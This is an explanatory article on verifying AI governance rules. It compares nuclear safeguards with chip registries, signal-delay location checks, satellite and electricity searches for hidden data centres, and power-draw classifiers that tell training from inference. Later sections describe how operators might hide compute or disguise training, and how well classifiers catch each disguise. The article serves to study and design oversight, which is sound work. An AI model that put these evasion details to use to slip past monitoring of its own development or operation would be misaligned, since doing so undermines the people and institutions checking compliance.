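# Verifying rules on software and data: monitoring technology, reporting duties and their costs

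## Why software and data are harder to verify than nuclear material

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. It is best known from arms control, where rival states have checked each other's nuclear promises for more than fifty years. Since about 2023, researchers in a small field have studied whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence (AI). The rules they have in mind would, for example, require a developer to test a powerful AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, or to stop developing a model that fails such a test. Such rules apply to software and data, which behave very differently from uranium.

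Verification is easy to confuse with monitoring and with transparency norms. Monitoring means collecting evidence by observation or measurement, such as by photographing a building from a satellite or reading a power meter. Verification is the judgement that someone then makes from the evidence. A transparency norm is an expectation or legal duty to disclose specified information about one's own activities. A company that publishes its model's test results follows such a norm, but the results remain unverified until someone else checks them.

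*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The Prover, whose compliance is in question, may be a company or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The Verifier, which checks that compliance, may be a regulator, a rival government or an international body. In a treaty between two powers, each side is usually both Prover and Verifier.

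Checking normally starts from a declaration, the Prover's own statement of what it has or what it did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the same lead author, explains that even false declarations help because they force a cheating state to tell a detailed lie. An inspector has to know about most of a state's bases to disprove its total number of missiles, but if the state reports a number for each base, one visit may be enough. Syria told inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave acid filtration as the purpose.

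### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its facilities that hold nuclear material, apart from mines and a few other types, and reports how much uranium and plutonium each one has. Inspectors then visit and check the accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending samples to laboratories. For material in storage, they install cameras and seals that show tampering, so they don't have to measure everything again.

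The stock of nuclear material at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the stock at the end. Inspectors call any gap "material unaccounted for".

The IAEA decides how big a gap matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that enrichment concentrates) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. The agency also sets a deadline based on how long a prepared state would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their compounds, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched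 uranium. Inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, though according to Baker critics consider these intervals out of date because modern plants enrich much faster.

Inspectors use quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. Suppose a state has taken a little material from one container in ten in a large store. The chance that *n* precise measurements all miss the affected containers is about 0.9 to the power *n*, so 22 measurements give a 90 percent chance of detecting the theft and 29 give 95 percent, but reaching 99 percent takes 44. The IAEA has settled on a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

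Politics and budgets help to keep the IAEA's significant quantity where it is, so it is not purely a physical threshold. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that it is not the minimum needed for a weapon, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

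Nuclear verification has a good record, with one large exception. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states, and none obtained a weapon while still a member. The exception is Iraq, which came close in the early 1990s using secret facilities that inspectors at the time had no good means of finding. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement that gives inspectors access to many more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

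Even nuclear material can be measured only if inspectors can reach it. A year after the war of June 2025, inspectors had not been able to visit the affected Iranian facilities, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. The agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

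### What software lacks

Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation. Inspectors can weigh them, and nobody can copy them.

An AI model, by contrast, is a file. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Training means computing those numbers from data, such as large collections of text. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. A rule on AI may concern the weights, the training data, or the code that controls training or inference.

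Code, training data and model weights are not scarce in the way plutonium is. Anyone with the skill can write code, and much training data consists of text that others can gather too. Weights come closest because the first copy of a leading model is extremely expensive to compute, but duplicating it costs almost nothing.

Counting the files on a disk is also of little use to a Verifier. Ten copies of a model contain nothing that one copy does not, and a slightly altered copy may behave like the original without matching it bit for bit. Stored weights give off no signal that an inspector could detect from a distance, so a disk that holds a forbidden model looks the same from the outside as any other disk.

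Copying is the main reason software and data are harder to verify than nuclear material. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less plutonium to count, but copying weights from a data centre leaves the original in place, so the accounts still add up. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge it extremely difficult for a Prover to show that nobody has copied a given set of data. They see this as part of a wider asymmetry: a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks the capability, or that no secret team is working on it, takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Nuclear inspectors face the same asymmetry, but they can partly address it with a closed material balance, which is not possible for files.

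### When the violation lies in the use

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden ends. Operators can rearrange the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations to enrich it for bombs, and ordinary reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. Inspectors can cope with this because the forbidden use leaves physical evidence, either uranium that is too highly enriched or missing material. They do not have to learn where missing material went, because under a comprehensive safeguards agreement the IAEA counts removal "for purposes unknown" as diversion, just like removal for weapons.

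Permitted and prohibited AI training may leave no physical difference for an inspector to find. The chips that trained a translation model last month can train a prohibited model this month, and afterwards the same chips are still in the same racks. Harack and colleagues call computation "universal and fungible" because any suitable hardware can carry out a given calculation, and without further information an outsider cannot tell which machine did so. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but neither reveals what the machines are computing. Code is ambiguous in the same way, since one training program can process either harmless text or biological sequence data that a rule forbids using.

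A Verifier therefore often has to examine an activity, whereas a nuclear inspector could examine an object. Examining an activity risks exposing the Prover's most valuable secrets. The same difficulty helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol.

### Cyber weapons as the hard case

A cyber weapon is software written to break into, disrupt or damage other people's computers. Such weapons show what verification would be like if there were only software to check. According to Harack and colleagues, someone in any country could build one on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, and measures to verify limits on such weapons "may be nearly impossible to achieve". They say this while comparing cyber weapons with AI, and the claim is not based on a trial, but the reasons for it are easy to work out.

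If a treaty limited two states to fifty cyber weapons each, and each handed over a list of fifty, neither could tell whether the other had a fifty-first. The extra weapon would fit on a memory stick, and building it would have required no unusual facility, purchase or power supply. The states also could not safely show each other the programs on their lists, because each could then copy the other's programs and repair the weaknesses they exploit.

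Even after a cyber attack, the victim generally cannot be sure who was responsible, so the threat of punishment deters less. By contrast, a nuclear test shakes the ground, and analysts can locate it using a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations.

Advanced AI would be just as hard to verify if anyone could create it on a laptop. In 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that training a system of even middling significance costs at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the equipment this buys is difficult to hide. For any given level of capability, however, this advantage is temporary. As chips become better and more numerous and algorithms use them more efficiently, a system that requires a huge data centre today will need only a modest one later. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They think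 it should oversee the newest capabilities while others prepare defences against them. Their scheme also largely excludes small-scale use of a finished model, though they concede that such use might be dangerous. A stolen copy running on a few machines presents a Verifier with much the same problem as a cyber weapon.

### What remains physical

Large-scale AI still needs chips, electricity, cables and staff. The chips matter most. An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations used in training and running AI models, and developers of leading models use many thousands of them together. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to build verification on computing power:

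- advanced AI cannot do without it;
- large installations are detectable;
- an authority can withhold chips from someone, which it can hardly do with an algorithm that has already spread;
- computing power is measurable;
- few companies control it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Chips have most of the properties that make plutonium manageable. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other resources and found them less suitable. Electricity has many other uses, so tracking all of it would intrude on everyone. Data and algorithms are hard to track because they take up so little space.

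Because the number of chips is finite, a Verifier can also put an upper limit on how much computation remains hidden. The usual unit for the amount of computation in a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For example, a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, can carry out about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the Verifier confirms declared work amounting to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at most 0.3 × 10²⁵ is left for undeclared work, which is too little for a secret second run of the same size. The Verifier can thus account for operations roughly as nuclear inspectors account for kilograms of material. The limit holds only for chips the Verifier knows about.

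Electricity use, cables and staff can also show that a declaration is wrong. Working chips draw power, chips that work together exchange data over cables, and people have to install, program and maintain the chips.

Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation that would reveal a hidden store, and AI has no settled equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, but they call this definition imprecise and expect policymakers to revise it as technology changes. The deadline for detection also differs, because a bomb programme still has manufacturing to do after it diverts material, whereas a finished set of weights is ready to use and copy. To prevent a forbidden model from existing, a Verifier has to detect the training run while it is under way, which for the largest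 models means within months.

Specialists disagree about how useful the nuclear precedent is. Many policy writers reject an "IAEA for AI", citing differences in technology and enforceability. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets that argument aside and examines 24 of the agency's tools individually. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that every facility must submit. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound but its feasibility low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list. Baker is more hopeful about the long run, finding that the main foreseeable obstacles to checking AI training through its chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has already overcome. This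 would require substantial preparation, including developing methods of inspecting chips without exposing the owner's secrets. No such methods existed when Baker wrote.

### Hashes and commitments

One advantage of software over uranium is that a Prover can use a hash to fix a record in advance without showing it to anyone. A hash is a short string computed from data, which changes if the data change and does not reveal them. With the common method SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. A file of many terabytes also gives 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

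A commitment is a hash that the Prover hands over in advance, so that it can later prove that the data it shows are the original data. Say a developer completes the list of its training data on 1 March, computes the hash and sends those 64 characters to the Verifier, who learns nothing about the list from them. In June the Verifier asks to inspect the list under secure conditions and computes the hash again. If the two strings match, this is the list of 1 March. If the developer quietly deleted an embarrassing entry in May, they differ. (Where the data are short enough to guess, the Prover adds a long random string before hashing, because otherwise the Verifier could simply hash one guess after another.)

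Nuclear inspections use a cruder version of the same idea. Operators of some plants must declare certain deliveries on arrival and then hold the material for a set time, during which an inspector may visit at short notice. In both cases the Prover must commit to its declaration before it knows what the Verifier will check. But a commitment does not make the declaration true, and the hash of one list does not reveal whether there is a second.

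### Four questions for any check

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework for AI and identified four things that a Verifier has to establish. The table lists them as questions, each beside the closest IAEA objective.

| Question | Example of a violation | Closest IAEA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Prover produce its declared models and outputs as claimed? | The developer declares one training run and carries out another | Detect diversion of declared material |
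| Do the declared models, data and code meet the rule? | An honest declaration lists prohibited training data | None |
| Do the declarations account for all large-scale use of known data centres? | A declared data centre runs a second, secret project | Detect undeclared production at declared facilities |
| Are there hidden data centres or large scattered groups of chips? | The Prover operates an undeclared site | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |

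An undeclared site is a facility that has relevant computers but that the Prover has not reported. The question of content has no real nuclear counterpart. To check compliance with a treaty, a nuclear inspector mostly needs to know how much plutonium there is and where it is. A Verifier may know exactly which model a company trained and still have to test whether it is dangerous.

If the Verifier can settle all four questions in the Prover's favour, then all large-scale use of AI chips complied with the rule. But each answer comes with some doubt, and a Prover set on cheating will do so where detection is least likely. If the chances of detection on the four questions were 95, 90, 90 and 40 percent, the scheme would catch a careful cheat about 40 percent of the time, and spending money to raise the 95 percent figure would not improve that. Baker and colleagues note that a Prover might also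 commit several small violations, each under the threshold, that together make a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each question lower than the one for the overall rule, for example at half.

Not every rule requires all four answers. Verifying that a particular model passed a particular test requires only the first two, but verifying that nobody in a country has trained a model above a certain size requires all four, because it means showing that something has not happened.

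Nuclear safeguards failed in Iraq on the fourth question, which remains the hardest for them. In November 2026 the IAEA did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment site at Isfahan in Iran, or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency relies mainly on national intelligence services, which have their own satellites and spies, for tips about such sites. For AI, the remote methods of observation that states call national technical means would have to distinguish a building full of chips from other buildings that draw a lot of power.

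## Finding, counting and locating the computers

A Verifier can limit hidden computation only on the chips it knows about, so it needs an inventory of AI chips and a way to search for any missing from it. The inventory tracks each chip from the factory through sale and shipping to a data centre. The search starts with buildings that could hold many chips.

No treaty limits AI chips yet, and most practical experience of tracking them comes from American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls and has to work out where chips go after they leave the seller.

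### From the factory to a registry

Production records are the most complete source because so few companies make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in producing graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. They are the manufacturer TSMC, the three firms that make the fast memory used with the processors, and the Dutch company ASML, which alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A Verifier with access to these companies' records would know how many chips left the factories. It could also check the records against each other. If the memory makers had shipped enough memory for 1.1 million chips and the chip makers reported only 1 million, the companies would have to explain the difference.

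Sales records show who first bought the chips, and outsiders can partly reconstruct this information without seeing any company's internal accounts. The research group Epoch AI uses financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

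Sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is, and they go out of date as soon as the buyer resells it. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The designer may lose track of it along the way. Caro (2026) writes in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, grew rich without knowing where its chips went.

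Customs data fill some of the gap by listing the sender, recipient and goods for each border crossing. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers, and identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. This shows that an outsider can reconstruct diversion from paperwork, but only after the chips have moved. Customs data also miss transfers within a country and rely on shippers' declarations, which may be false.

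These sources have not stopped smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which sets a minimum, but nobody knows how much of the trade remains hidden. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

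A chip registry would bring the records together in a central list of every chip's identifier, owner and location, which the parties would update whenever a chip changed hands. The Verifier could then draw up a balance like the one for nuclear material. Suppose the registry lists 50,000 chips in a country in January. During the year, imports add 8,000, exports remove 1,000 and owners certify that they have scrapped 2,000, so 55,000 should remain. If inspectors can find only 54,200, then 800 are missing.

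The registry omits chips made before it existed unless their owners declare them. Checking its entries by hand is slow. Chip companies have sometimes had employees watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips.

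### Counting chips on site

Inspectors can test a registry without counting every chip by drawing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If 1 percent of a site's listed chips are missing, a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At a data centre that should hold 20,000 chips, inspectors could detect the loss of 200 this way.

Seals on crates and racks spare inspectors from recounting the chips inside, just as seals do for stored nuclear material. Seals work better for chips in storage than for chips in use, because technicians have to open working racks to replace failed parts.

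A count shows which chips were at a site on the day of the visit, but not where they were the week before. It covers only buildings that inspectors have a right to enter.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check shows roughly where a chip is without a visit. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.

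Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go from the server to the chip and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 kilometres between them. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

This is an upper bound and not a position, because many things can lengthen the delay but nothing can make the signal outrun light. Cables take detours, network equipment holds messages for a moment, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip in the next building with a slow connection might also take 10 milliseconds to answer. (Light is about half as fast again in a vacuum as in fibre, so a Verifier that wants to assume nothing about the link should allow 150 kilometres per millisecond.)

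A server in Singapore might check the location of a chip that its owner has declared to be in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres of the server, which rules out all of China. If it takes 50 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 5,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Beijing. The slow reply leaves the declaration unconfirmed but doesn't prove that the chip has moved. The Verifier can try again from a second server, whose circle may overlap only partly with the first server's, or send an inspector.

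The method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its researchers found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap, and recommended combining it with a central registry. Two years later, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* reached a similar but more guarded conclusion. In it, Feldgoise and two colleagues compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four of their criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

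The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Tavenner reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. These results come from a model, not a field trial, and compare the two methods only with each other. The researchers warn that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that others have paid too little attention to. They expect the checks to make smuggling more expensive and to produce leads for inspectors to follow up.

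Confirming a chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Location law and vendors' software in late 2026

Location checks are close to becoming a legal duty in the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification for covered chips, according to the text in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A House committee approved a looser version in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

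The committee's version allows a year instead of 180 days and lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal-delay checks and periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to prevent such preparation.

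The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

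On 9 December 2026 the act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If passed, the act will apply to chips sent abroad, but a treaty partner would also want to know about the chips that stay in the United States.

Vendors have begun tracking chips before the law requires it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from signal delay and from telemetry, the readings that machines report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software covers more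 than 100,000 GPUs, but there are roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. Customers run the software on their own machines, whereas the CSET researchers recommend that a certified third party operate the measuring servers.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Records and location checks cannot find a chip that never entered the inventory, so the Verifier has to look for the building that houses it. A site's size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the combined performance of its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts.

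Satellite images show buildings, construction work and, most usefully, cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which the site has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what the cooling equipment looks like at three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings this small: a site needs only about 2,000 m² |
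| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioners; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have such units |

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes mainly from one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They caution that a single open study shows detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find.

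The usefulness of a search also depends on how many false alarms it produces. Say a country has 50,000 large buildings, ten of which hide a data centre. A classifier that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others gives the Verifier about 500 false leads to check.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists infrared imaging, which shows heat, as a way to detect undeclared data centres, though factories and other large users of energy give off heat too. Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but a state can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration from cooling machinery might confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use for finding unknown sites.

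Electricity records show which customers draw a high, steady load, as data centres do. This rules out most offices and shops, but not smelters, paper mills, chemical plants or cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A data centre drawing only 100 kilowatts can't be picked out from millions of ordinary businesses. Getting the records also requires the utility's cooperation, and they leave out power that a site generates itself. Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a complement to satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may have an unusual electricity bill, or vice versa.

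### How much outsiders have mapped

Epoch AI's public database is the best measure of how much open sources can reveal about AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through company announcements, news, third-party databases and social media. They then estimate each site's power and computing capacity from commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The first release covered 13 large American data centres with about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent.

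The other 56 percent may be missing only because Epoch started with the largest sites and is still adding more. The 44 percent is not a detection rate, since many of the owners had announced their sites and the world total is itself an estimate. An inspectorate with legal access to sales and electricity records should find a larger share of cooperative owners' sites. The database does not show how many sites anyone could find if the owners wanted to hide them.

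### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster in their July 2026 taxonomy. They think others could trace most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch had not traced to a company, which would leave about a million unaccounted for as the upper limit. The practical limit is surely lower, because a site with a million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,000 megawatts. They judge that even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

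They don't estimate how long such a site would stay hidden, but we can calculate how long it would need to reach the limits in the proposals they survey. Those proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the times are as follows.

| H100-equivalents | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁵ FLOP | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
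|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |

The sites that satellites tend to miss are too slow to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations in a practical amount of time. If the limit were 10²⁴, however, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and the site would look like a supermarket in satellite images.

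Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into three tasks: stopping known sites from breaking the rule, bringing new chips to known sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They then look for each task's "enforcement breaking point", the size of site below which the measures stop working.

They expect control of known sites to work whatever the site's size, because in the worst case inspectors could cut the power to the building. They think control of new chips would also work, since governments could halt production at the few relevant factories. Only the search for hidden chips becomes unmanageable as sites shrink. But if every new chip went to a known site, the Verifier would have to search only for chips that existed when a state joined the agreement.

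The two favourable ratings rest on generous assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leave out consumer GPUs and assume that states carry out the measures successfully. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Nobody has built such a system, and the smuggling estimate of 450,000 chips, enough to fill 45 sites of 10,000, suggests how many a weaker system can let through.

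### Falling needs and scattered training

As the computation needed for a given capability falls, so does the size of the site that a Verifier has to find. If that computation fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 100,000 of today's chips would take about 10,000 after two years and about 1,000 after four. Satellites could not reliably find a site with only 1,000 chips.

Decentralised training could have the same effect sooner. Developers usually put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips constantly exchange results over very fast links. Low-bandwidth methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less, so the groups can be in different buildings. Ten thousand chips could then be split evenly across 100 sites, none with a distinctive appearance or power bill. Koopmanschap and Barten add that such methods might use consumer GPUs,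 which most registries would not list.

Scattering the computers across more sites gives the Verifier more chances to discover the cheat. If the Verifier has a 2 percent chance of finding each of a hundred sites, it has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is only 0.5 percent, the overall chance is 39 percent. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent. In practice, finding one site would probably lead investigators to others through shared suppliers, staff or network connections.

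Meanwhile, the most advanced training has become easier to detect. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Remote sensing can therefore still detect training for the newest capabilities, even as training for older ones becomes harder to detect.

For those older capabilities, the better defence is to track individual chips from the factory, since a registry entry is as useful for a chip in a container of 100 as for one in a hall of 100,000. That works only while a handful of companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the industry is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Ansari is less confident, and warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is already shrinking.

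## Telling from power use whether chips are training a model

A registry and location checks can show where chips are, but not what they are computing. If a rule lets a data centre run finished models (inference) but forbids it to train new ones, the Verifier has to tell the two apart, preferably without seeing the Prover's code or data. Electricity use can help, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. Several studies in 2026 tested how well this works, including against operators who try to disguise training.

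### Why training leaves a trace

Each step of training has three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run data through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work out how changing each weight would reduce the error. They then update the weights, and the next step begins. Inference uses only forward passes.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this as a physical limit on how well training can be disguised. Someone hiding a training run can spread the energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid using the energy that the training requires.

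The update is also recognisable, because it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and the chip briefly draws less power. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this phase does the most to make training recognisable.

When many chips train one model together, they all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results. The group's power use drops by around 30 percent during each exchange, about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't share this pattern, because requests arrive at random and differ in length.

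A verifier needs to see how the power readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 ways of running models without training them and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. In 101, the figure was in the range typical of training.

### Readings that chips report about themselves

Rahman and Tajdari used nine signals that Nvidia's chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the largest data-centre chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

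The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2 percent of the time, and five seconds of readings were almost as good as thirty. It also worked on GPU models that were not among its examples, with at least 99.4 percent accuracy on undisguised work. The signals contain no weights, training data or code.

The researchers then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds they invented 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. It detected every disguise it had been trained on. When they left one family out of the training examples and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 92.2 percent. The hardest disguises to detect came from the last round, in which the imagined cheat had a copy of the previous classifier and studied it for weaknesses. Without training on these disguises, the classifier's detection rates fell to between 43 and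 87 percent.

Disguised training was easier to detect when it ran on several chips, at 99.6 percent or more, because traffic between the chips gives more clues. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but no test used more than eight.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. If the cheat only rents chips, the cloud company that owns them can collect the readings itself. A cheat who owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be needed:

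- a way to read the sensors that the owner cannot alter;
- a signature on the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the Verifier;
- proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

Tamper-resistant readings and monitoring software of this kind do not exist yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

### A probe that the Verifier owns

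Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power supply of one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, by clamping a probe around its power cables and taking about 10 million readings a second. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so its readings do not pass through the Prover's software.

They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not among its examples.

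Another 680 recordings were of training disguised in four ways to look like inference. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, and how much each disguise slowed training on the four models for which the researchers report this. The ranges mostly reflect differences between models.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other three | Training speed lost |
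|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

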